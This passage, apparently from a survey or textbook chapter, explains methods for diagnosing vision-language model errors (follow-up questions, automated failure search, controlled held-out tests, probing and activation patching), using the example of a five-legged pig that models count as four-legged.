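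To test whether the order itself mattered, the researchers took one correct and one incorrect statement from the same reasoning and repeated both at its end. Accuracy was 82.8% when the correct statement came last and 20.9% when the incorrect one did. Adding a sentence that the two disagreed, without indicating which was right, raised accuracy to 66.6% when the incorrect statement came last and left it almost unchanged, at 81.8%, when the correct one did. A model's written description of a picture can therefore influence its answer. When the written reasoning is available, the last statement about the relevant detail is a good place to start looking for the error.

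A vision-language model's (VLM's) reasoning usually agrees with its answer. In *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (2026), a language model that read only the reasoning predicted the VLM's answer in 94.3% of 250 cases. This agreement is useful for following an error through a calculation, but it doesn't show that the reasoning produced the answer, because reasoning built to fit the answer would agree with it just as well.

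Disagreement between a system's reasoning and its answer can be more informative. Balasubramanian and colleagues quote a model that described a refrigerator as farther away than a door and then concluded that the refrigerator was closer. Such reversals were more common when a cue pointed to the wrong answer, so a reversal suggests that something other than the written reasoning determined the answer. But reversals were less common with image cues, which the models also acknowledged least.

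### Having a second model name the error

A second model can read many transcripts quickly and label each error. In *MMErroR*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured how accurate such labels are on errors of known type. GPT-5 wrote wrong solutions to questions about pictures, each with one error in perception, knowledge, reasoning or understanding the question. Reviewers discarded incoherent and ambiguous cases, leaving 1,997 of 10,000. The best of 12 VLMs, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, named the type of error correctly 66.7% of the time, while human experts scored between 76% and 90%.

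Knowledge errors made up 44% of the set, so a program that always answered "knowledge error" would have beaten three of the 12 models. Scores fell when the models could also answer "no error", from 66.7% to 61.4% for Gemini and from 58.2% to 40.0% for Qwen-VL-Max. Since every solution contained an error, the benchmark doesn't measure how often a model reports errors in sound reasoning.

Labelling real errors is probably even harder. The reviewers removed solutions whose error fitted more than one type, but real errors often fit several. More importantly, each *MMErroR* solution is wrong because of its planted mistake, whereas a real system's stated reasoning may omit what drove its answer. A second model that reads "I can see two front legs and two hind legs" will naturally diagnose a perception error, even if the system can draw a box around all five legs.

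Correctly labeling the type of error can help a model answer the question. On 200 of the questions, Gemini answered 82.5% correctly when shown the faulty solution, 84.0% when also told which step was wrong, and 90.5% when told the type of error instead of the step. LLaMA-4-Maverick improved much less when given the type, from 74.0% to 76.5%.

Agreement between two labelling models can also be misleading. In *Grounded Deliberations Help Multi-Robot Teams Collaborate on High-Stakes Tasks* (2026), two language models read 360 transcripts of robot teams and agreed 80% of the time on whether to apply the label "wrong reasoning". Cohen's κ was only 0.17, which implies about 76% agreement by chance. Judges that see the picture can still overrate wrong answers. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) gives examples in which small VLMs gave high scores to fluent replies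 that miscounted objects.

A narrower task suits a second model better. When Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues had GPT-5.2 check picture descriptions against verified ones, its judgments closely matched people's. So it is safer to have the second model list the claims in a transcript that need checking than name the cause of the error.

### Turning a reason into a test

In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) built a tool for finding the source of errors in text-only reasoning. It separates checkable statements from remarks such as "Let us consider this approach", and links each conclusion to the statements it rests on. In their example, a model writes that the Hubble telescope was launched in 1992 and subtracts 1992 from 2025. The date is wrong, so the reasoning is valid but starts from a false fact. When the reasoning is about a picture, a follow-up question can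 check such a fact in place of looking it up.

*Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar, 2025), an earlier version of the racket study, calls a model's explanation a "falsifiable hypothesis". The best way to use any stated reason is to test it as one, by working out how the system should answer another question if the reason is true and then asking that question in a fresh session. The table applies this method to three reasons a system might give for its answer about the pig.

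| Stated reason | Test | Reply the reason predicts | Reply that counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I can see two front legs and two hind legs" | Ask for a box around every leg | Four boxes | Five boxes |
| "The fifth shape is the tail" | Mark the shape and ask what it is | "A tail" | "A leg" |
| "Pigs have four legs" | Show five posts with the same size and spacing as the legs, and ask how many there are | "Five" | "Four" |

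The system should probably answer the test question differently if its stated reason is false. "Do you see four legs?" doesn't work, because a system that relies on a prior would say "yes" just as a system that had miscounted would. The test with the posts also needs a control, a version with four posts, to which the system should answer "four". Without it, a system that says "five" to any such picture would pass.

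Qwen3-VL-8B drew five boxes on the edited pig. If it gave the first reason, the boxes would be evidence against that reason and would suggest that the model perceived something it didn't use in its answer. Four boxes would be consistent with that reason but wouldn't confirm it, because a prior can affect the boxes as well as the answer.

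## From a single error to a claim about what the system has learned

Suppose that boxes, a written description and an edited picture all suggest that a system detected the pig's fifth leg and answered "four" anyway. That diagnosis covers one answer about one picture, whereas the claim "it counts legs from memory" also predicts how the system will answer about a three-legged cow that nobody has shown it. To support that claim, an investigator needs more errors, a description of what they have in common, and new cases that could prove the description wrong.

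### Looking for more errors of the same kind

One way to find related errors is to base each new question on the previous reply. *ConMe* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) automated this for 919 photographs. GPT-4V and four small open VLMs described each photograph. GPT-4V then read the descriptions and wrote questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, about details the small models had missed. The small models answered these questions in their own words, and GPT-4V used their replies to write a second, harder round.

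The small models had scored 83–91% on an older benchmark with the same photographs. On the new questions they scored 54–59%, where guessing gives 50%. Most of this drop comes from selection, because Huang and colleagues discarded every question that all four models got right. Before they did so, accuracy in the second round was only 1 to 7 points lower than in the first. Discarding the easy questions lowered it by another 12 to 23 points. Three models that played no part in the selection, including GPT-4V itself, scored 11 to 15 points lower than on the older benchmark, which is better evidence that the questions are hard. However, people who checked a sample of the questions found errors in about 20%.

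An investigator can also work backwards, by fixing the answer and searching for questions that produce it. Liu, Xiang and colleagues (2018), in *Inverse Visual Question Answering*, trained a question generator for this purpose with the reward

r = r_g · r_d · r_v.

Here r_g is the probability that the target system assigns to the chosen answer, r_d is 0 for a duplicate question and 1 otherwise, and r_v is 1 for a well-formed question and 0 otherwise. Black-box access is not enough to train the generator, because r_g requires the system's answer probabilities, but anyone can then ask the system the finished questions and read its answers.

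Liu, Xiang and colleagues call the resulting questions and answers the model's "belief set". They sorted 500 examples by hand for each of four models, and 35–51% were wrong about the picture or asked about something irrelevant or absent. For one picture of food on a tray, every model gave the chosen answer a higher score for "what food is in the basket?" than for "what food is on the tray?". Retraining one model on a more balanced set of questions raised its share of correct beliefs from 58.8% to 65.4%, but lowered its score on the older benchmark from 64.6% to 62.2%. Before retraining, the model had probably relied on some faulty patterns that raised its score on the older benchmark.

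For the pig, one would ask the system to count everything countable in the picture and see which questions it answers with "four". If it says "four" only for the legs, the tendency is specific to legs. If it also says "four" for the two ears and six fence posts, it may simply favour that answer, and what it has learned about pigs has little to do with the error.

### Training a model to ask the questions

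Prompting a model to write hard questions works only moderately well, so two recent projects trained the questioner on the target's failures. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Differences That Matter*, call their system AuditDM. Its auditor is a small VLM, Gemma3-4B, which looks at a picture and writes a question about it. The auditor can also write a caption from which an image generator makes a new picture, or an instruction for an image editor. The target and a group of reference models then answer the same question about the same picture. The auditor's score is

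s = 1 if the target's answer differs in meaning from the reference answer, and 0 otherwise.

In each training step, the auditor makes several attempts, and training adjusts its weights to favour those that scored above the group's average. This requires no human-written answer key because Liu, Mao and colleagues assume that a question is answerable if the reference models agree on its answer, and that the target is rarely right when the reference models are all wrong.

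In a test with 20,000 attempts on PaliGemma2-3B, a small open vision-language model, an untrained auditor prompted to be challenging exposed a valid failure in 21.4% of attempts, and the trained auditor did so in 91.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 supplied the correct answers, and people checked the cases where the two models disagreed.

The 91.1% is probably too high. In a separate check, people examined 1,000 items on which the target and the reference models disagreed. Only 81.3% were real failures of the target, while in 11.5% the question was ambiguous and the target's answer was acceptable, and in 7.2% nobody could have answered the question from the picture. If nearly a fifth of the disagreements are not failures, it is hard to see how more than 90% of all attempts could be failures. Still, even a rate near 80% would be a large improvement.

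Another model, Gemma3, summarised the failures and sorted them into more than 20 types, such as reading clocks, comparing sizes and understanding signs. PaliGemma2-28B unexpectedly did worse than the 3B version at counting, recognising colours and emotions, and avoiding claims about things that weren't in the image. Some of the image editor's small changes to irrelevant objects also altered the larger model's answer but not the smaller one's.

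Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, replaced the reference models with a single judge. Their questioner writes two questions about each photograph, the target answers, and Qwen3-VL-30B-Thinking decides whether each question is valid and each answer correct. A valid question is grammatical, stands on its own, needs the picture and has one clear answer. The reward for a question is

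R = a · (d₁ + d₂) · V · (1 − C) − b · (1 − V).

V is 1 for a valid question and C is 1 for a correct answer, so only a valid question with a wrong answer receives a reward, and an invalid question receives a penalty of b. The term d₁ is high when the question differs in meaning from earlier successful questions about the same photograph, and d₂ is high when the question's first two words have been rare so far. Both a and b are fixed weights.

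The table shows the results with Qwen2.5-VL-3B as both questioner and target. Gemini 3 Flash, which took no part in the training, judged the questions and answers.

| Questioner | Valid questions | Wrong answers to valid questions | Skills covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 83.7% | 32.2% | 109 |
| ConMe's two-round method | 76.6% | 39.9% | 107 |
| Trained with the full reward | 83.4% | 47.6% | 126 |
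| First trained on existing hard questions, then with the full reward | 86.7% | 50.7% | 109 |
| Trained without d₁ and d₂ | 89.7% | 66.7% | 108 |

The last row has the highest failure rate and is the least useful for finding patterns. Without a reward for variety, the questioner settled on a few templates, such as "How many...", and exploited a weakness it had already found.

Human judges agreed with Gemini on 80% of its verdicts about validity and 75% of its verdicts about failure. Jain and colleagues call this strong agreement, but a quarter of the failure verdicts are in dispute, so the failure rates are rough. The ranking of the methods may well still be correct.

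To name the failures, a VLM listed the skills that each valid question required. A program grouped similar skills, and a language model labelled the groups. Some weaknesses persisted in larger targets. The 3B target failed on 57% of the 3B questioner's questions about logos, and a 7B target and Qwen3-VL-8B each failed on 49%. But on questions that required detecting fine differences, the failure rate fell from 58% for the 3B target to 44% for the 7B target and 12% for Qwen3-VL-8B.

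### What an automated search misses

Both methods find where a system fails, but a category such as "counting" doesn't identify the cause. A system can get a counting question wrong because it overlooked an object, recalled the usual number or misread the question. The skill labels of Jain and colleagues narrow down the cause less than they appear to, because their trained questioner's questions needed 3.3 skills on average. One question asks about a traffic light that has to be found by its position relative to both a train and a stop sign. A wrong answer counts as a failure of every skill the question needs, though only one may have been at fault. The questions also became longer and more roundabout during training, so their wording may have caused some of the later failures.

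The failure rate also depends on the questioner. Qwen3-VL-8B failed 23.5% of the questions about user interfaces from the 3B questioner and 50.0% of those from a 7B one. Neither rate measures how often the system fails on questions people ask.

AuditDM's second assumption, that the target is rarely right against all the reference models, breaks down when the target is the strongest model. Suppose that the target is wrong on a share t of questions, that the reference answer is wrong on a share c, and that these errors are independent. Leaving out questions that both get wrong, the share of disagreements that are real failures of the target is

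t(1 − c) / [t(1 − c) + c(1 − t)].

With t = 40% and c = 10%, the target is wrong in 86% of disagreements. If the target improves to t = 5% and the reference models stay the same, that share falls to 32%, and the reference models are wrong in the other two-thirds or so. Training the auditor would increase the reference models' share of the errors, because the auditor earns the same reward for a question that misleads them as for one that misleads the target.

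AuditDM gives no reward for finding errors that all the models share. The five leading models that Vo, Dang and colleagues tested almost always got the leg counts of altered animals wrong. If the target and the reference models all answer "four" about the five-legged pig, AuditDM records agreement and misses the error. The judge in the other method also misses an error whenever it makes the same mistake as the target. Models are especially likely to share habits that come from common knowledge, so a person looking for these habits still has to supply the correct answers.

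In a search over many categories, some will look bad by chance. If 126 skills were each tested with 100 questions, and all had a true failure rate of 48%, the worst would still show a rate of about 61%. An investigator who concluded that the system was especially weak at that skill would be wrong, and only testing it on new questions would reveal the mistake.

### Predicting answers nobody has seen

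The natural way to test a claim is to use it to predict the system's answers before looking at them. *It Takes Two to Tango* (Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues, 2017) and *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) studied how well people can do this for a VQA model from 2016. In one task, people predicted whether the model would answer correctly, and in the other, they picked its exact answer from 1,000 possibilities. Each person saw one question, such as "How many people are there?", with 100 different pictures. Some people saw what the model had done after each of their first 50 guesses, and the last 50 pictures served as the test.

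| Basis for the prediction | Right or wrong? | Exact answer |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most common outcome | 58.3% | 31.4% |
| People without feedback | 62.7% | 21.3% |
| People after 50 examples with feedback | 75.8% | 51.1% |

For the exact answers, the first row uses the model's most common answer to each question. This baseline is hard to beat, and people without feedback scored below it. After 50 examples with feedback, people beat it by 20 points, so they had learned more than which answers were most common. Some had noticed, for instance, that the model based its count of people on the general layout of the scene.

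Some people also saw an explanation, either the model's confidence in its top five answers or a map of the image regions that had influenced it. The explanations made no statistically significant difference in either task, but with only 14 people for each kind of explanation in each task, the study could have missed a modest benefit. When the researchers tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that were not there.

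The 2017 paper also tested teaching people with groups of 4 to 16 pictures for which the model had given the same answer, which resembles how people usually look for patterns in errors. During training, these people guessed the model's answer correctly 68.7% of the time, compared with 49.3% for people who saw single pictures. On new single pictures, they were correct only 41.6% of the time, compared with 51.1% for the other group. Similar errors make a pattern easy to see but give little information about where the pattern stops, so an investigator also needs cases in which the system behaved differently.

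Predicting a model's failures does not require explaining them either. A small neural network given the model's 1,000 answer probabilities predicted its failures with 81% accuracy, better than the trained people, but did not show why they occurred. A failed prediction can refute a claim about memory, but a successful one supports the claim only if rival claims do not predict the same result.

A claim may also hold in new data but with a different strength. In *SPELUNKA*, Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied models that rank pictures by how well they match a text. For the query "person", some of these models ranked pictures with certain features, such as a smile, unusually high or low. Of 15 such preferences found in one collection of faces, 14 had the same direction in another. But one model's preference for pictures with a shirt kept its direction but shrank from 6.1 percentage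 points to 0.4, which left it with almost no practical importance.

Parent and colleagues also work out what happens when an unreliable program labels the pictures. If it detects a feature in a share α of the pictures that have it and wrongly reports it in a share β of the others, then on average

measured difference = (α − β) · true difference.

The same formula applies when a language model scores a system's answers. With α = 75% and β = 25%, a true 20-point difference between two groups of questions shrinks to 10 points but keeps its direction. This holds only if the scorer is equally reliable for both groups. A scorer that is itself biased toward the answer that pigs have four legs would make more mistakes on the altered animals and could hide the effect entirely.

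### A small held-out test with controls

At least two other claims could explain the error about the pig. The system may tend to miss one part when counting, or it may favour the answer "four". More pictures of five-legged mammals could not distinguish between the three claims, because the system would answer "four" under all of them. The test needs pictures for which the claims predict different answers, including a control group of things that have no familiar number of parts.

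The table gives invented results for such a test, with 20 new pictures in each row. The posts have the same size and spacing as the legs, and the same editing program added or removed one post.

| Pictures | "Recalls the usual number" | "Overlooks one part" | "Favours four" | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammals with five legs | Four | Four | Four | 16 "four", 3 "five", 1 "six" |
| Mammals with three legs | Four | Two | Four | 13 "four", 5 "three", 2 "two" |
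| Birds with three legs | Two | Two | Four | 14 "two", 5 "three", 1 "four" |
| Five posts | Five | Four | Four | 17 "five", 3 "four" |
| Three posts | Three | Two | Four | 18 "three", 1 "two", 1 "four" |

The claim about memory predicts 78 of the 100 answers, the claim that the system overlooks a part predicts 36, and the claim that it favours "four" predicts 34. The last two do worse than assuming that the system always answers correctly, which predicts 48.

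The control group matters most for the five-legged mammals. The system answered "four" for 16 of these 20 pictures but for only 3 of the 20 control pictures, which show five posts. That is a difference of 65 percentage points. With so few pictures, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 41 to 89 points, but even a 41-point difference is too large to be explained by trouble counting five upright shapes.

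Across the 60 altered animals, the system gave the usual number of legs 43 times, or 72%, with a confidence interval of 59% to 82%. This supports the claim that it usually gives the normal number of legs for mammals and birds with one leg too many or too few. The broader claim that it counts from memory is not yet supported, since nobody has tested altered logos, clocks or chairs. If those produce the same pattern, the habit is not limited to legs. The 13 correct answers about animals are also worth examining, since they may share something, such as an extra leg that stands apart from the rest.

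Such a test needs three precautions. The investigator should write down the predictions and the scoring rule before asking anything. The pictures should show new animals, because another edit of the original pig tests little beyond the original error. The investigator should also avoid choosing pictures because they are difficult for this system, as *SABRE* did for Gemini 3.5 Flash, since that would inflate the failure rate.

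### Faults planted on purpose

A held-out test shows whether a claim predicts a system's answers. To measure how often the whole procedure finds the true cause, researchers have to know that cause in advance, which is easiest if they build it into the model themselves. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) built 130 models this way in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*. These models recognise objects and return a score, so they are simpler than VQA systems. Each combines an object detector with a second program that lowers the score unless a chosen attribute is present. One, for example, detects birds but gives a full score only if there is a beach in the background.

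An agent run by Claude Sonnet 3.5 could send pictures to the model, read the scores, and generate or edit new pictures. Once the agent had a claim, a separate step produced new pictures that should score high if the claim was true and others that should score low. If the scores of the two sets did not differ enough, the agent revised the claim and tried again. In one case, it first claimed that a model recognised teddy bears in educational settings. The new pictures showed that the scores followed children's contact with the bear, not the classroom. To grade the final claims, Li and colleagues used ten pictures of each kind and counted how often the claim correctly predicted a high or low score. The agent's claims improved over successive rounds and were better than those of agents that did not test their own conclusions.

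Faults with two causes were much harder. If a model needed both attributes, such as a bench that was wooden and on a beach, the agent found both in 80% of cases. If either attribute was enough, it found both in 20%. These rates are rough because there were only five models of each kind, but Li and colleagues sensibly suggest that the agent stopped once it had found one cause that worked. Human investigators can easily do the same. If a system answers "four" both when it recognises a pig and when one leg is small, a test with clearly visible legs will confirm the claim about memory but not reveal the other fault. After confirming one cause, it is worth removing it and checking whether the errors stop.

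The agent also did worse on unnatural dependencies, such as an apron detector that responded only to aprons worn by men. Li and colleagues suspect that the agent's expectations limited the explanations it considered. Planted faults are a limited test, because a rule attached to a system is more clear-cut than a pattern the system learned in training. There is good reason to distrust a method on real systems if it fails on planted faults, but success shows only that it can find causes of that kind.

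With a finished system, an investigator can plant a misleading cue in the input instead of a fault in the system. *PragMatch* (2026) does this for models that judge how a caption relates to its picture. It adds a misleading cue to a caption, or masks an existing cue, without changing the true relation. On one kind of caption, a few added words lowered the accuracy of LLaVA-v1.6-7B from 85.9% to as little as 9.4%. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 99.3% to between 76.1% and 88.3%, so it relied on the cue only partly. Because the original and altered captions differ only in the edit, comparing them gives stronger evidence than comparing captions from different sources.

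*SpurLens* (2025) looks for cues that occur naturally. It sorts photographs of an object by how clearly they contain a possible cue, and subtracts the recognition rate without the cue from the rate with it. It then does the same for photographs without the object, to see whether the cue makes the model report it anyway. This is easier than editing photographs, but those with and without a cue may also differ in lighting, crowding or viewpoint. A cue found this way is a good candidate for a controlled edit.

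### Testing a claim by repair

A claim about a fault also implies which repair should work. If the system recalls leg counts instead of using what it detects, making it locate the legs first should help with altered animals but make little difference to the posts, which it already counts well. It should also help more than repairs aimed at other faults, such as sharpening the picture. A repair that improves everything equally is weak evidence for the claim, because extra computation or a clearer prompt could have the same effect. Swapping the remedies, as in *See, Think, Use*, helps rule out these other explanations.

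Retraining is another kind of repair. Liu, Mao and colleagues trained Gemma3-4B on the questions and pictures that AuditDM produced. As a control, they trained another copy on the same original pictures with questions from an untrained model.

| Test | Original model | Same pictures, ordinary questions | AuditDM's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench (general) | 67.6% | 69.6% | 75.0% |
| MMStar (general) | 46.1% | 45.6% | 52.4% |
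| RealWorldQA (everyday photographs) | 54.5% | 56.3% | 61.4% |
| POPE (absent objects) | 85.1 | 84.2 | 85.5 |

The control shows that more training on these pictures explains only a small part of the gain. It doesn't show that AuditDM diagnosed the weaknesses correctly, because AuditDM's data also contained generated pictures, and the scores rose on tests that mix many skills. A better control would train the model on questions that an auditor wrote for a different model. If those questions helped just as much, the benefit would come from hard questions in general.

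Even a successful repair leaves the original cause uncertain, because retraining creates a new system that may have learned a way around the fault. Suppose an investigator trains the system on pictures of altered animals and it begins to answer "five" for five-legged pigs. It may have started to base its answer on the legs it detects, or it may have learned that traces of editing mean an unusual number. The investigator could distinguish these explanations by testing it on pictures of four-legged pigs in which only the tail was redrawn, since the right answer is still "four".

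A failed repair is also easy to misread. The claim may be wrong, the repair may have been too weak, or a second fault may now be causing the errors. It helps to check first whether the repair changed the specific behaviour it targeted. Training taught Qwen3.5-27B to count coloured blocks, but the model still made errors about the most common colour, which is evidence against the claim that miscounting was the main cause. If a model told to locate the legs produces wrong boxes, the repair never took place, and the claim about memory remains untested.

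## Comparing the diagnosis with what is inside the system

If a system draws four boxes around the legs of a five-legged pig, this suggests a perception error, but boxes are outputs too, and the model may represent the fifth leg internally without this affecting what it draws. Researchers who have a model's weights can look for such representations directly. Their results support some diagnoses based on follow-up questions and cast doubt on others. The studies of vision-language models below all used open models, mostly small ones, so their findings may not hold for the leading commercial systems.

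### Reading and swapping internal states

The language model in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small VLM, has 36 layers. Each layer updates a vector, called the hidden state, at the position of each word and image patch. The model computes the first token of its reply from the hidden state at the last position of the prompt, so that position matters most for a one-word answer.

A probe reads information from a hidden state h. The simplest kind is linear and calculates a score for each possible label:

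scores = Wh + b.

To train a probe for leg counts, researchers run the model on many pictures with known counts, store the hidden states from one layer, and adjust W and b until the right count usually gets the highest score. If the probe also does well on new pictures, the count can be read from that layer.

A direct readout tests the vision encoder without the language model, often with no training. For example, to find which of four points in one picture matches a marked point in another, the tester takes the encoder's vectors for the patches at those points and picks the point whose vector is most similar to the marked point's.

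Probes and readouts show that information is present, but an intervention is needed to show that the model uses it. In state swapping, a form of activation patching, researchers run a model on a picture of a normal pig and on one of a five-legged pig. They then copy a hidden state from the second run into the first and run the remaining layers. If the output moves towards "five", the copied state contains information that affects the answer.

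### Encoders that outperform their own systems

*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared VLMs with direct readouts of their own encoders on six tasks that need little outside knowledge. Each VLM was an existing model that joined a frozen encoder to the language model Vicuna, so the encoder was identical in both tests. The table shows the results for DINOv2, an encoder trained only on pictures.

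| Task | Guessing | Encoder readout | VLM | VLM with a blank picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the same point in two views of a scene | 25% | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% |
| Match object parts, such as the left legs of two animals | 25% | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% |
| Match parts with the same function, such as handles | 25% | 41.1% | 15.5% | 15.4% |
| Say which of two objects is closer | 50% | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
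| Match the style of a painting | 50% | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% |
| Find the odd object among three or four pictures | 25–33% | 59.8% | 31.5% | 31.1% |

On most tasks, the VLM did little better with the picture than without it. Yet the same readouts mostly still worked on the image vectors inside the language model, so the information was still present there. Fu and colleagues also trained each part of the VLM separately on 5,000 examples per task, adjusting the same number of weights in each. On most tasks, training the language model helped more than training the encoder or the connector.

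The readouts had an easier task than the VLMs, though. For the matching tasks, Fu and colleagues compared the vectors exactly at the marked points, while a VLM has to find the marks, interpret the question and name a letter. For distance, they trained an extra network on depth data. Some VLM scores are also well below chance, which suggests that unusable replies or other format problems lowered them. Format can't explain everything, since tuning the prompt on 1,000 examples helped only slightly.

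The results are also old for this field. Zhang (2026), in *Seen but Unsaid*, tested Qwen3-VL-8B on two of the same benchmark tasks. The model scored 66.9% at matching points in two views, compared with 17–29% for the VLMs that Fu and colleagues tested. At matching object parts it scored only 36.7%, compared with 23–30% for the older models. Zhang always took the most probable letter as the answer, so badly formatted replies could not lower these scores. The gap has evidently narrowed for matching points, but not much for matching object parts.

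An encoder readout can also underestimate a VLM's abilities. Takishita, Gala and colleagues present evidence from three VLMs that the language model can make up for weak visual features (*LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*). A detail that no single encoder vector reveals may become readable once the language model has combined several.

When a system fails a perception question, such as which of two points matches a third, its encoder may still have captured the relevant detail. The language model may be unable to use that detail, so replacing the encoder could be a waste of effort.

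### The correct count in the middle layers

The five-legged pig is one of the altered pictures that Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) used in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* to follow a count through a model. They studied Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B on 197 pairs of pictures. Each pair has a normal and an altered version with different correct counts, such as an ostrich with two legs and one with three. The 3B model answered 138 of the normal pictures correctly but only 6 of the altered ones. For 131 of those 138 pairs, it gave the same answer for both versions.

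Zhou and colleagues used ordinary photographs to train a separate probe for each layer, which read a count from 1 to 9 from the hidden state at the last position of the prompt. They then applied the probes to altered pictures for which the model had wrongly given the familiar count, including only layers where the probe was more than 90% accurate on new photographs. In 49.8% of these errors for the 3B model and 62.5% for the 7B model, a probe at some middle layer gave the correct count a probability above 50%, before later layers shifted to the familiar one.

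This suggests that the box test can miss many errors in which the model saw the relevant detail but didn't use it. Among Qwen3-VL-8B's errors on the edited pictures, the box test of Ding and colleagues labelled only about 28% "seen, not used". This figure and that of Zhou and colleagues come from different models and different selections of pictures, so the gap between them only roughly indicates how much the box test misses. In the remaining 38–50% of the errors that Zhou and colleagues examined, no layer met the criterion, and a perception error remains plausible.

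The 50–62% figure should also be read with some caution, because a count had to pass the threshold at only one of many layers, which gives a fluctuating probe several chances to hit the right number. One could check this by measuring how often the probes give more than 50% to a count that is neither correct nor familiar. A subtler problem is that Zhou and colleagues trained the probes only on photographs that the model had counted correctly, so the number in the picture always matched the number the model was about to say. The probes may therefore read the model's tentative answer rather than the number of legs it has detected.

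### Does the readable count affect the answer?

Zhou and colleagues next asked whether a change in the readable count went together with a change in the output. For each pair p and layer l, they calculated

u = s(altered) − s(normal) and M = t(altered) − t(normal).

The probe's score for the altered picture's correct count minus its score for the familiar count is s, and t is the same difference in the model's own output scores. If the middle layers influenced the answer, pairs with a large u in those layers should also have a large M. In the 3B model, a one-standard-deviation increase in u went with an increase in M of only 0.12 for layers 12–23, but 0.88 for layers 24–35.

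A strong link in the last layers is expected, because the output comes directly from them. The weak link in the middle layers is more informative, because the correct count could often be read there. The other two models showed the same pattern, with a lasting link starting about 59% of the way through the layers in one and 77% in the other.

The swapping test, which Zhou and colleagues ran only on the 3B model, tests for a causal effect rather than just a correlation. They ran the model on the normal picture, replaced the hidden state at the last position of one layer with the state from the altered picture, and measured how far t moved towards the new count. Swaps in layers 4–10 had a negligible effect. The average shift was 0.067 after layer 26, rose to 0.223 after layer 27 and reached 0.301 at the end. Almost all of the rise at layer 27 came from its attention step, in which a position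 gathers information from other positions.

These shifts are small. The scores are logarithmic, so a shift of 0.301 multiplies the odds of the new count against the familiar one by only e^0.301, or about 1.35. A swap after the last layer gives the same output as the altered picture, so the whole edit also multiplies these odds by about 1.35 on average. An extra leg that raises the odds by about a third will rarely overturn a strong preference for the familiar number, which fits the diagnosis of unused perception well.

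The claim that the model ignores the middle layers is less certain. Zhou and colleagues swapped the state at one position and left the image positions as they were in the normal run, so later layers could read the normal picture again and overwrite what the swap had introduced. The jump in layer 27 looks like an instance of this. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* swapped the states at all positions and changed 60–84% of outputs from the answer in the picture to the familiar one. Swapped states can evidently have a large effect when no conflicting information from the input remains.

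Zhou and colleagues also trained the 3B model on altered pictures, then copied groups of the trained layers into the original model. Accuracy on the pictures they analysed rose from 11.6% to 65.2% as they replaced more of the later layers, but only to 24.3% when they replaced the middle layers alone. This again suggests that the errors arise in the later part of the model. But the training pictures came from the same set as the analysed ones, so the trained layers may partly have memorised the answers.

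### Blurring the picture

If a model detects details without using them, its answers should stay the same when those details are removed. Zhou and colleagues tested this on twelve benchmarks by blurring each picture in seven steps, until even the outlines of objects were indistinguishable. They counted an answer as unchanged only if it stayed the same at every step, which excludes answers that change and later return by chance. Random yes-or-no guesses would match the original answer at all seven steps only once in 128 cases.

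| Model | Answers unchanged at every step | Change in accuracy, all answers | Change in accuracy, unchanged answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 32.2% | −22.8 points | +0.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28.7% | −28.4 | +3.1 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B | 48.1% | −12.4 | +0.9 |

So benchmarks give credit for many answers that don't depend on fine detail. In one example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered that some cows were eating hay, although the official answer was grains. As the blur increased, its answer stayed the same, but its explanation moved from what was visible to what cows usually eat.

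But an unchanged answer doesn't show that the model ignored the original picture. The clearest result came from RePOPE, which asks whether an object is present. Blurring left about half of the answers unchanged, and 93.3% of those were correct, while overall accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8%. A simpler explanation is that the model used every clear picture and answered "no" whenever blurring left nothing recognizable. That would produce almost exactly these figures, because "no" is the right answer to about 57% of the questions. The original "no" answers would all stay the same and be mostly correct, while the "yes" answers would change. Ruling this out would require counting the unchanged "yes" and "no" answers separately.

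Blurring needs no access to the model's internals, so it can also serve as a follow-up test for a single error. With the pig, people can first establish the step at which the legs become uncountable and the later step at which the animal is no longer recognisable as a pig. If the system keeps answering "four" until the second step, the kind of animal probably triggers that answer. A system that had miscounted the legs might also keep its answer for a while, so the result is more convincing if the same system changes its count of ordinary fence posts once they blur together.

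### How much of the blame shifts from perception to use

Two other studies from October 2026 classify errors by what information can be read from inside the model. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) asked models about the colour, material or shape of objects in over 6,000 images. They trained a probe to detect whether the model represented both the object and its correct attribute. By their estimate, the evidence was present but unused in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's. Allowing for the probe's mistakes, they give lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%.

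This is nearly the reverse of what Ding and colleagues found with boxes, where about 72% of Qwen3-VL-8B's errors on edited pictures counted as "see errors". The questions differed, and naming a colour is easier than noticing an extra leg, but the gap is large enough to suggest that behavioural tests attribute too many errors to perception. A system fails a box test whenever it can't express what it detected, while a probe can pick up information that the system can't express in any form.

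*Encoded but Disconnected* (2026) sorts errors into three classes with two checks. If the wrong answer is one the model generally favours, such as "yes", the label is "prior-override". Otherwise, the label is "encoded-but-disconnected" if a middle layer carried the correct answer and "perception failure" if it didn't. The order of the checks matters, as it does for diagnostic questions. In a model that favours "yes", every wrong "yes" is labelled a prior-override, even if the model could not make out the object. *Encoded but Disconnected* states that its labels are operational and are not claims that a middle layer "knows the answer".

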